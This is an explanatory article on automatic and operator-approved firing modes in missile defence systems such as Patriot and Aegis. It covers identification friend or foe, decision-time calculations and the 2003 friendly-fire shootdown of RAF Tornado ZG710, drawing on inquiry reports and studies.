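# Automatic Engagement Modes in Missile Defence and Their Record of Mistaken Shootdowns

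## Why missile defences can fire without human approval

Air and missile defence systems detect, track and shoot down aircraft, missiles, rockets and shells before they reach a ship, base or city. Examples include Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system; Aegis, which combines the radar, computers and missiles aboard US Navy cruisers and destroyers; and Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that serves as a warship's last defence. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in 28 such systems, cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that 89 states operate air defences of some kind.

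Most of these systems can run in more than one mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a target and fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. Patriot and Aegis have offered an automatic mode since the 1980s. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that they have this mode because some air and missile raids would be too large for human operators to handle.

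Crews of these systems have also shot down the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The military calls losses like those in 2003 fratricide, meaning a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Any account of a mistaken shootdown must establish which mode the system was in, who decided to fire, and what information was wrong. These are separate questions, because an operator can approve a shot at an aircraft that has been misidentified.

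Air defence used computers well before any of these weapons existed. In the Second World War, gunners followed enemy aircraft by hand, even when a gunsight corrected their aim. According to Work, the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then the threat of atomic attack on the United States led to the change. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s. It combined reports from radars around the country's edge, created a record of each reported target, and showed its operators which defences were within range. The operators gave the order to engage. Later, SAGE could send updates directly to the weapons without a person relaying them. In 1956 the US Navy began work on the Naval Tactical Data System, which Work describes as a smaller SAGE for the air defence of naval task forces. Both systems at first automated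 the handling of target information and left the decision to fire to people.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement means assigning a weapon to a target and firing at it. It comes at the end of a longer chain, which soldiers call the detect-to-engage sequence or the kill chain. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divided the chain into 17 functions. Seven steps are enough to show where people are involved: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, fire and assess.

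A search radar first picks up an echo, which shows only that something is there. A computer links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and course. It then uses the track to classify the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, based largely on speed and trajectory. All these steps can run without human action, though an attentive operator can question a symbol on the screen.

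Identification, the judgment of whose object it is, is separate from classification, and either can be wrong when the other is right. *Meaning-less Human Control* describes what usually goes into identification. The system compares the track with its approved engagement zones, which are based on data about civilian flight paths and friendly military flights. Some systems also query the aircraft electronically. The operators consult their rules of engagement, the orders that set out when they may fire.

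If there are several targets, the command computer then ranks them by preset criteria. In semi-automatic mode, the system waits for an operator to approve the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator vetoes the shot before launch. After launch, the crew can call off the interceptor only if the system's design allows it. Finally, the sensors show whether the target is still coming. If it is, an operator or the computer must order a second shot, which requires another approval in semi-automatic mode.

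Because approval comes so late, the person who gives it works from the results of the earlier steps and seldom sees the target except through the same equipment. Fighter pilots can be in the same position. In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Paul Scharre, an analyst who helped to shape Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, explains that a pilot firing beyond visual range has no picture of the target and relies on computer data and an understanding of the overall situation. Approval is therefore a good safeguard when the operator knows something the computer doesn't, but a poor one when both depend on the same faulty track.

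### Approval, veto and no human role

Scharre distinguishes three relationships between a person and a machine. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for input. With a human "on the loop", the machine continues by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. When the task is firing a weapon, a person must approve the shot in the first case, can veto it in the second, and has no role in the third.

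If the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are attending to another track or cannot decide, a system that fires unless vetoed will launch a missile, while one that requires approval will not.

Official American definitions follow the same division. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Under this definition, some damage may occur before operators step in. A supervisor can cut short a series of wrong shots but may well be too late to prevent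 the first. Scharre notes that operators may not realise a system is malfunctioning until it has already engaged something it should not have.

Under the directive, a crew that sets a system to fire at all incoming anti-ship missiles has not "selected" its targets, because a general class of objects does not count as a specific target group. A specific target group would be something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft.

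*Meaning-less Human Control* uses a finer scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking it. At the second, they choose from a list that a program suggests; at the third, they approve a target that the program has chosen; at the fourth, they have a limited time to veto the attack; and at the fifth, the program attacks without them. The study classes the third level as "on the loop", whereas Scharre's definition would put it "in the loop". It argues that when a defence operates at machine speed, approval becomes in practice a time-limited veto. This has some merit as a description of how much thinking the operator gets to do, but it goes too far as a description of the mechanism. Even if operators judge equally poorly under both arrangements, an operator who does not respond prevents the launch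 when approval is required and allows it when there is only a veto.

Even when nobody can intervene, people have already made decisions by writing the engagement parameters and switching the system on. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* proposes the phrase "human-starts-the-loop" for this arrangement. Aegis crews set the parameters through doctrine statements, which are rules that trigger an action for any track meeting set conditions. The commentary puts Patriot and Aegis in this category, while Scharre and Work treat them as supervised systems. The disagreement is partly about time, because a veto makes little difference if no one has time to use it.

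### How identification friend or foe works

The electronic query in the identification step is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. An interrogator beside the radar transmits coded pulses, and a transponder aboard the aircraft decodes them and transmits a coded reply. The query and reply use different frequencies, commonly 1030 and 1090 megahertz in the United States, according to RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*.

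The codes come in several formats, called modes, which are unrelated to a missile battery's firing modes. Mode 3 is the standard air traffic control format, which military and civilian aircraft share. The controller assigns a code, the pilot enters it by hand, and Mode C adds the altitude. None of this is secret, so an enemy could send the same kind of reply. Mode 4 and its successor, Mode 5, use encryption. A valid reply requires the right equipment and cryptographic key, so it is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

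Mode 4, which RF Cafe calls the only true method of telling friend from foe, can positively identify only friends. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes the purpose of Mode 5 as positive identification of friendly platforms that carry a transponder. Identifying hostile or neutral aircraft requires other information. A hostile aircraft will normally give no valid encrypted reply, and neither will an airliner, which carries no military transponder. A friendly fighter may also appear silent because its transponder has failed, someone loaded the wrong key, the airframe blocks the signal, or the interrogator on the ground is faulty. Sometimes the pilot has switched the transponder off on purpose. Army Recognition's *New Raytheon IFF transponders will help protect pilots from friendly fire* (2023) describes "going dark" as a sensible defensive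 measure that also makes it harder for allies to recognise one another. A check before take-off does not guarantee identification in flight. Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017) reports from the official inquiry that ground crew had confirmed that the IFF of the Tornado lost in 2003 was working.

Mode 5 offers a remedy for some of these cases. Just before firing, a crew can send a "lethal interrogation", a last query designed to draw a reply even from a friendly transponder in standby. In a large joint test off the US East Coast in June 2013, DOT&E found that both Patriot and Aegis needed to improve their use of it. Aegis could not come online at the start of its part in the test because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. The Navy then corrected the manuals. These findings are old and concern equipment that the services were still introducing,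 but they show that a query can go unanswered because of a problem on the side sending it.

A crew that gets no reply therefore has to work out what the track is by elimination, from the lack of a reply, the track's speed and height, and its distance from known flight paths. This reasoning improves with time, because the crew can gather more evidence as the aircraft keeps flying.

### How much time a crew has

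For a ship, the curve of the Earth sets the limit. A missile flying just above the waves stays hidden below the horizon until it is close, however powerful the radar. Geometry gives the distance to the horizon from a height *h* as √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, and engineers allow for this by using a radius one third larger than the real one. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the range at which a radar can first detect a target becomes

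distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height).

For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, this is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 800 metres a second covers it in about 35.

The crew cannot use all of this time. Suppose that the radar and computer take 10 seconds to form a reliable track, that the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 km away, and that its interceptor averages 900 metres a second. The interceptor then needs between 5 and 6 seconds to reach the meeting point, and the crew has the remaining time to classify the missile, identify it and decide whether to fire. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship. The table applies them to the two speeds above and to two Russian anti-ship missiles,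 the Kalibr and the Moskit, assuming that every missile flies at a constant speed and an altitude of 5 metres. The speeds for the Kalibr and the Moskit (16.08 and 61.75 km a minute) are those that Jones and colleagues took from open sources.

| Missile speed | From horizon to impact | Left for classifying, identifying and deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 268 m/s (Kalibr) | 103 s | 69 s |
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 60 s |
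| 800 m/s | 35 s | 13 s |
| 1,029 m/s (Moskit) | 27 s | 6 s |

The fixed delays matter most when the missile is fast. Increasing its speed from 300 to 800 metres a second cuts the total time by a little more than three fifths, but the time for deciding by almost four fifths. Raising the radar helps only modestly because range grows with the square root of height, so doubling the mast to 40 metres extends the range to about 35 km. A radar in an aircraft at 8,000 metres would have a horizon of about 378 km for the same missile. At 300 metres a second, that would give about 21 minutes of warning, if the radar were powerful enough and could pass its data to the ship. Egyptian boats demonstrated the danger to navies in October 1967, when they sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying Soviet-supplied missiles.

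Ballistic missiles climb high and become visible much earlier. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from MIT, gives flight times for two Iraqi missiles: 3 to 4 minutes for the Al Samoud and 6 to 7 for the Al Hussein. It allots 20 seconds to detecting the launch, 10 to 60 to verification by the crew, and 20 to choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor. These rough figures total 50 to 100 seconds, with all of the variation coming from human verification, so even the shorter flight leaves some time for the interceptor's own flight.

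Jones and colleagues estimated how much time such budgets leave for each step. In their easiest scenario, a long-range warning radar detects a drone 58.7 minutes before it arrives, and in their hardest, an Aegis radar detects a hypersonic missile 1.5 minutes before. Divided evenly among 17 functions, this leaves about three and a half minutes per function in the easiest scenario and five seconds in the hardest. For an intermediate scenario of 9.72 minutes, they set the degree of automation by risk, so the machine collected data and an operator chose the attack. The resulting sequence was too slow, and they concluded that the defenders would have to accept more automation and more risk. This result should carry limited weight, because the team assumed how long human decisions take instead of measuring it, and because 9.72 minutes implies a missile range of about 2,000 km, while their table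 lists 12,000 km. Still, the conflict is real, since people need time for the steps where mistakes do the most harm.

### When many missiles arrive at once

A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defence can handle one by one. If one person needs 10 seconds, again an illustrative figure, to check a track and approve an engagement, that person can approve six engagements in the table's 60-second window and one in the faster missile's 13-second window. If ten of the slower missiles cross the horizon together, the defence cannot fire at four of them, however many launchers are ready. In general, the number of engagements that can be approved is the window divided by the time per approval, rounded down, then multiplied by the number of people who can approve independently. Firing again after a miss uses up another approval.

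A crew can raise this limit without using automatic firing. A second operator with a separate console doubles the number of approvals, if the two do not have to consult each other. An operator might approve a whole group of tracks with one action. Approvals could also take 5 seconds instead of 10, which raises the number from six to twelve, though an operator probably cannot check much more than the colour of a symbol in that time. Each of these methods gives up some of the scrutiny that approval is meant to provide.

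Slower missiles also become a problem when enough of them arrive together. By Bertuccelli's figures, a crew that spends a minute verifying each missile could handle at most three or four during the flight of an Al Samoud salvo, even if every other step took no time. At 10 seconds each, it could handle 18 or more.

The Department of Defense directive allows supervised automatic weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for even one approval, while a saturation attack leaves enough time for one but not for the number needed. Scharre concludes that keeping a person in the loop against such attacks would not be feasible in most cases. His clearest example is the active protection system on an armoured vehicle, which shoots at rockets so close that no human could react. The timing calculation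 supports his conclusion for fast sea-skimming missiles and large salvos.

Time pressure is a much weaker reason for firing automatically at aircraft. At roughly an airliner's cruising speed, 250 metres a second, an aircraft needs almost 21 minutes to cover 310 km, the detection range that Jones and colleagues list for the Aegis radar. It needs nearly seven minutes to cover 100 km, their figure for Patriot. A crew facing one such aircraft can repeat the IFF query, watch for a turn, call another unit and ask a commander. But the crew can use those minutes only if it knows the track is an aircraft. If the system classifies the track as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself, the operators will act as if they had only the time a missile would allow.

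## How Patriot switches between approved and automatic firing

Patriot's basic fighting unit is the battery, which has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control shelter called the engagement control station. During an air battle, only this shelter is staffed. The U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists a crew of three: an officer, an enlisted operator and a communications specialist. The officer and the operator, called the tactical control officer and the tactical control assistant, sit at separate consoles. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. According to Bertuccelli, the officer judges a target's identity and decides whether to engage it, and the assistant fires the missile.

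A battalion has up to six batteries and its own control shelter, the information and coordination central, which resembles a battery's shelter but has no radar. Its crew combines the batteries' tracks, settles conflicts when two batteries identify the same aircraft differently, and can order a particular battery to fire. Above the battalion, a brigade headquarters or regional control centre can assign targets, change identifications and restrict firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot units also come under the Air Force's operational control. He reports that in 2017 the Air Force still kept authority over every Patriot shot, a restriction dating from the shootdowns of 2003. Until then, crews could fire in self-defence on their own authority.

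A battery operates autonomously when it loses contact with its battalion headquarters because of jamming, or because the headquarters is moving or under attack. It can then exchange tracks directly with other batteries. Autonomous operation changes who gives permission to fire but not the engagement mode, so the battery's own operator may still need to approve every shot.

### The two engagement modes

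In both modes, the computer draws up a ranked list of threatening targets, the to-be-engaged queue. For each target it works out how long the battery can wait before firing:

time to last launch = target's time to reach the defended site − interceptor's flight time.

If an aircraft would reach an airfield in 90 seconds and the interceptor needs 35 seconds to meet it, the interceptor must launch within 55 seconds. The computer recalculates the queue every second. Targets that threaten the most important sites come first, and among targets of equal importance, those with less than 10 seconds left move to the top.

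In semi-automatic mode, the operator selects a target, normally the first in the queue, and presses the engage switch. When the battalion orders the engagement, an alert appears in the battery's shelter, and the assistant there acknowledges it and presses the switch.

In automatic mode, the computer works through the queue itself and moves to the next target if it cannot engage the first. The operator can still order a shot by hand or stop one. The operator override time, which can be set from 0 to 30 seconds, is the minimum time a target must stay on the queue before the system fires. A dash beside the countdown marks a target that the system is holding only to give the operator time to review it. At 30 seconds, an attentive operator can look at the track's history and perhaps repeat an IFF query. At zero, the system may fire as soon as the target is within reach, which leaves the operator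 little practical chance to stop it.

After launch, the crew's one drastic remedy is to switch off the radar's transmissions. This destroys any interceptors in flight, but it also stops the battery from searching for or tracking other targets.

It is less clear whether a crew can choose one mode for ballistic missiles and another for aircraft. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual describes a single choice, but it predates the upgrades, beginning in 1988, that gave Patriot a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles. The Army's 1997 manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, describes the same basic choice between the two modes, but leaves detailed tactics and classified capabilities to companion volumes.

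In his account of 2003, Hawley describes batteries as being in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which is the best public evidence that Patriot had separate settings for missiles and aircraft. The phrase suggests that a crew could allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles while still requiring approval for shots at aircraft, though Hawley does not explain how the setting worked. If so, whether a person had to approve a shot would depend on how the computer classified the track. If it mistook an aircraft for a ballistic missile, Patriot could fire without approval, even though the crew had meant to decide on aircraft itself.

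### Other conditions for firing

Identification has its own automatic and manual settings, separate from the engagement mode. In automatic identification, the computer scores each track using its location, speed, IFF replies, radar jamming and other signs. It adds points for signs of a friendly aircraft and subtracts them for signs of a hostile one. For example, an aircraft gains points for keeping to a safe-passage corridor and loses them for entering prohibited airspace. The computer then uses the total to classify the track as a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. The system has three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. The Army kept the values in a classified manual, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence it takes to change a track from unknown to hostile.

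The U.S. Army preferred automatic identification because it was faster and more consistent, and left operators free to deal with special cases. As a result, an operator in semi-automatic mode may approve a shot at a track that only the computer has identified as hostile.

Senior commanders use weapons control statuses to restrict firing. The table shows what the 1987 rules allowed a battery in automatic mode to fire at without an operator's command.

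| Weapons control status | Hostile track | Unknown track | Friendly track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No | No | No |
| Tight | Yes | No | No |
| Free | Yes | Yes | No |

An operator could still engage a hostile track by hand under weapons hold. The operator had to relabel a friendly track, and in some cases an unknown one, as hostile before engaging it. If nobody chose a status, the system used weapons tight. Commanders could give separate blocks of airspace their own status, such as weapons hold around a refuelling area and weapons free in a zone where no friendly aircraft should be. What a battery in automatic mode could shoot at therefore also depended on weapons status. With weapons hold everywhere, it would not fire at anything by itself.

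The launchers provide another check. Each has a key switch that hands control to the engagement control station. Once the switch is turned, the launcher's crew has one minute to get clear. According to Hawley, commanders in the 2003 war also began using launcher status to get a second look at targets. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned at least one launcher to ready.

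This restored a form of human approval, but it gave an ordinary preparatory order a second meaning. "Bring your launchers to ready" sounds like an instruction to prepare, but it amounts to an order to fire when automatic mode is on and an eligible target is in the queue. One of the 2003 shootdowns followed from that misunderstanding. An engage switch avoids this problem because it has only one purpose.

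Just before launch, the system makes a last IFF query. A valid encrypted reply in Mode 4 cancels the engagement and relabels the track as a true friend. A valid reply in one of the unencrypted modes, 1 or 3A, puts the engagement on hold. If the battery's IFF equipment is unavailable, the system skips the query and proceeds with the launch, although it could have been designed to stop the launch instead.

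### Logic inherited from Safeguard

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic-missile system, briefly deployed in the 1970s. He recalls a systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor telling him that the mode's engagement rules were adapted from Safeguard's, but he cites no design document to support this. The account is consistent with Hawley's observation that Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest step beyond the older Hawk missile system, while the automatic mode was a much larger one.

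Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to begin, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable, since almost any risk was acceptable in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly military aircraft and sometimes airliners, where tracks are more often ambiguous.

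A simple calculation shows why the same firing rule does not suit both. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real attack, *M* the harm if the defence fails to stop a real attack, and *F* the harm if it fires at something harmless. If the interceptor always works, firing causes less expected harm than waiting when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

For Safeguard, *M* was the destruction caused by a nuclear warhead and *F* was small because there was almost nothing friendly to hit, so firing made sense on very slight evidence. Bertuccelli suggests rough figures for Patriot, in which an unstopped missile might kill thousands and a mistaken launch fewer than ten. If *M* is 1,000 and *F* is 10, the threshold is about 1%. If the track is either an attacking aircraft that would kill 20 people or a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold rises to about 9%. If the friendly jet is replaced by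 an airliner carrying 290 people, it rises to about 94%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a rule suited to warheads would be reckless for an unidentified aircraft near an air route.

Hawley's early studies of Patriot, which began before the Army fielded it, supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. He calls the engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. A person might notice that a supposedly hostile track was behaving like a damaged friendly aircraft flying home, but the computer could allow for this only if its designers had foreseen it and written a rule for it.

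Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing. Once it is on, operators have few ways to influence the system's logic. The controls described in the 1987 manual partly address this criticism. Operators could change the weapons control status, alter the override time, relabel a track or stop an individual engagement. Under weapons tight, the system also left unknown tracks to them, but the computer normally decided which tracks were unknown. Hawley's criticism is strongest when the computer labelled a friendly aircraft hostile, because the shot would then go ahead unless an operator intervened unprompted.

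A battalion operator could also select a target and leave the timing to the computer. Once the operator marked the target to "process for engagement", the computer would order the best-placed battery to fire at the right moment. Operators used this function mainly for targets that the brigade had assigned but that were still out of effective range. One danger was that using it removed any existing order to hold fire on that target.

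### From fielding to the 1991 Gulf War

Hawley recalls that the Army advised against using automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in the mid-1980s. The Army kept the mode available because the logic already existed and some Cold War situations might have required it. Yet the U.S. Army's manual of February 1987 calls automatic the preferred engagement mode, "because of the anticipated intensity of future conflicts". Patriot could not yet engage ballistic missiles, so this preference must have concerned aircraft, the targets for which Hawley thought the mode unsuitable.

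The two accounts may describe different times, since the 1987 manual replaced a June 1984 edition and the guidance could have changed between them. Hawley also remembers a school of thought in the Army that favoured automatic operation from the start. The manual did not require every unit to use automatic mode. Each crew was to select it according to its unit's standing procedures, and the Army recommended weapons hold across most of the airspace where protecting friendly aircraft mattered most. Still, a manual from the time is better evidence of official doctrine than a recollection published three decades later, and it shows that the Army had accepted automatic firing in principle before it fought a war with Patriot.

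In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in combat to engage Iraq's Scuds, which were crude ballistic missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses, in which the automatic mode almost led crews to fire on friendly aircraft because of mistakes in classification or identification. No such shootdown occurred. Hawley writes that the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, and that its satisfaction turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

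The success behind this trust was disputed. Bertuccelli quotes Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who studied the Scud engagements, as saying that the interception rate may have been zero. A low rate weakens the case for firing on slight evidence. If an interceptor stops only one missile in ten, the benefit of firing falls to a tenth, and the 1% threshold calculated above rises to about 9%. Even a perfect interception record would have shown only that Patriot could destroy ballistic missiles, not that it could tell them from aircraft.

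In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley reviewed two decades of the Army's own assessments of how people worked with the system. A series of operational tests had found that Patriot's automated engagement logic sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and crew training and operating procedures did not reflect it. Users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with anti-radiation or ballistic missiles. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He draws partly on the boards of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns, whose reports are classified, so readers cannot check how much evidence supports that description.

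In 2017 Hawley wrote that operators began a new era in 1991 when they flipped the switch to automatic engagement. In 2007 he had described a change "by degrees" over Patriot's life, as each new threat brought more automation and moved the crew further from direct control towards supervision. The gradual version fits the manuals better. By 1987 the Army preferred both automatic identification and automatic engagement, so the crews of 1991 were working in a way that doctrine already favoured. The war increased confidence in automatic engagement. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on it and raised the matter with the people developing the system and its training, without effect.

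### The case for automatic firing

Hawley wants the Army to keep automatic mode. He argues that a ballistic-missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to control each step, and that semi-automatic mode does not give the crew enough help. He also cites saturation attacks as a reason.

For every shot, the computer must predict where the interceptor will meet the target, choose a launcher, reserve radar time to guide the interceptor, and check that the engagement will not interfere with others under way. No crew could do this by hand in the time available. But according to the U.S. Army's 1987 description, the computer also makes these calculations in semi-automatic mode, and the operator only has to press the engage switch. Later software for ballistic missiles may have divided the work differently, but on the public evidence, the need to automate these calculations is not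 by itself a reason to remove the operator's approval.

The short time available to judge a track is a better argument for automatic firing. Other sensors may warn a crew of a missile minutes in advance, but the crew cannot check the battery's own track until its radar has formed one. If the radar detects a missile at 100 km, the range Jones and colleagues list for Patriot, and the missile approaches at 1,500 metres a second, it arrives in about 67 seconds. If choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes 20 seconds, as Bertuccelli estimates, and the interceptor flies for 15, the crew has about 32 seconds to judge the track. That is enough to approve one shot, but if four such missiles arrive together and one operator must examine them in turn, the operator has about 8 seconds for each.

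An operator can also trust the system too little. Hawley notes that in a large attack, operators who supervise too closely may prevent the automation from keeping up. A crew with the system in automatic mode could cause this by setting a long override time. In the example of the four missiles, a 30-second override time would delay the first launch until almost the end of the 32-second window, leaving very little time for a second attempt if an interceptor missed.

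## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that he mistook for an enemy one. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's task in the war was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and the board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Both shootdowns began with a track that the computer had wrongly labelled as a missile.

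### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The Tornado, a British strike aircraft with the serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot interceptor hit it at 23:48 on 22 March in the time zone used by the British report, or 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so accounts give both dates. The crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

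The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent from about 18,000 feet. Their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

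The board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot system: the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules for engaging them, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, the routing of aircraft near the batteries, and the instructions to aircrew.

Patriot's criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. They included the track's flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. In an MIT thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, McCarthy (2013) explains that the Tornado was making a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway. With no IFF reply, this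 descent was enough to match the criteria. The board concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy argues that the battalion could have passed narrower criteria to the crew by voice radio, and the crew could have typed them in. If he is right, the Army could have corrected this fault without new equipment.

Classifying the aircraft as a missile also gave the crew authority to fire. The battery had no assigned role against aircraft, but its rules of engagement allowed it to shoot at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence without approval from outside the control station. The board found that the crew had followed these rules, but it counted the rules as a contributory factor because they did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

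Like Hawley, the board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system. It described this crew as fully trained, but Flight International, reporting on the same inquiry, called them "newly trained". Their training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. FlightGlobal reported that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

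It also reports that the interceptor destroyed the Tornado at a range of 25 km. At 250 metres a second, an illustrative speed for a jet, the aircraft would have needed another 100 seconds to reach the battery. The crew's one-minute deadline therefore applied only if the symbol on the screen identified the target correctly.

### Why the IFF check failed

Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier anti-aircraft missiles, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, reported no fault. Yet the RAF board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. McCarthy points out that the Rapier unit may not have queried the aircraft, or may not have noticed that it did not reply, so the lack of a fault report is weak evidence that the IFF was working.

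The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times, and the board ruled out the possibility that he had turned the equipment off. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation. Some such failures would not produce a warning in the cockpit, and the crew could use the procedures for a failed IFF only if they knew about the failure. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

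The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used alongside Mode 4. The board concluded that this had made the accident more likely, and McCarthy describes Mode 1 as a check that could have made up for the missing Mode 4 reply. The missing codes were a serious gap for a battery surrounded by friendly aircraft, but loading them might not have saved ZG710. If the Tornado's IFF had lost power, it would probably not have replied in any mode.

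The battery probably lacked the codes because it had no data link to battalion headquarters, which normally uses the link to send IFF codes and identifications from other sensors. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a crew with the information from the data link would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. In McCarthy's view, the radio relay was too slow for the crew to check with headquarters once the supposed missile had appeared. The battalion could still have used the relay earlier to pass on the codes.

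Planners could also have kept the aircraft and the battery apart. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return to Ali Al Salem, but whoever wrote them had not considered the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles.

British and American officials explained the cause differently. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and it disciplined no one. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and he named Patriot's wide classification criteria and weak rules of engagement alongside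 the IFF failure. The British explanation is more convincing because the transponder failure only left the Tornado unidentified, and Patriot's criteria then led the system to classify it as a missile.

### Whether the crew or the computer fired

The RAF board wrote that the Patriot crew were "operating autonomously", meaning that they were cut off from battalion headquarters. This does not establish whether an operator or the computer launched the interceptor. Press reports made the phrase easy to misread. Flight International stated that the system was in "autonomous mode" without explaining the term, and FlightGlobal wrote that this mode had led to the wrong classification. The board attributed the classification to the flight profile and the missing IFF reply, and said the isolation made it harder for the crew to notice the mistake.

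The Ministry of Defence's summary attributes the firing to the crew throughout, though it does not name the engagement mode. The board wrote that "the Patriot crew launched the missile", that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and that events might have gone differently if they had delayed firing. Central Command also found that the crew had fired. In *Army of None*, Scharre places people "in the loop" in both Patriot shootdowns and argues that they did not question the automation enough.

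There is some evidence for an automatic launch. In 2004 course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Bertuccelli wrote that the shootdowns were "believed to be" in automatic mode, but he did not explain who believed this or why. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic", but it was describing the system in general rather than these shootdowns. Hawley gives stronger evidence. He writes that commanders put launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost so that the system could "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that batteries were already using it.

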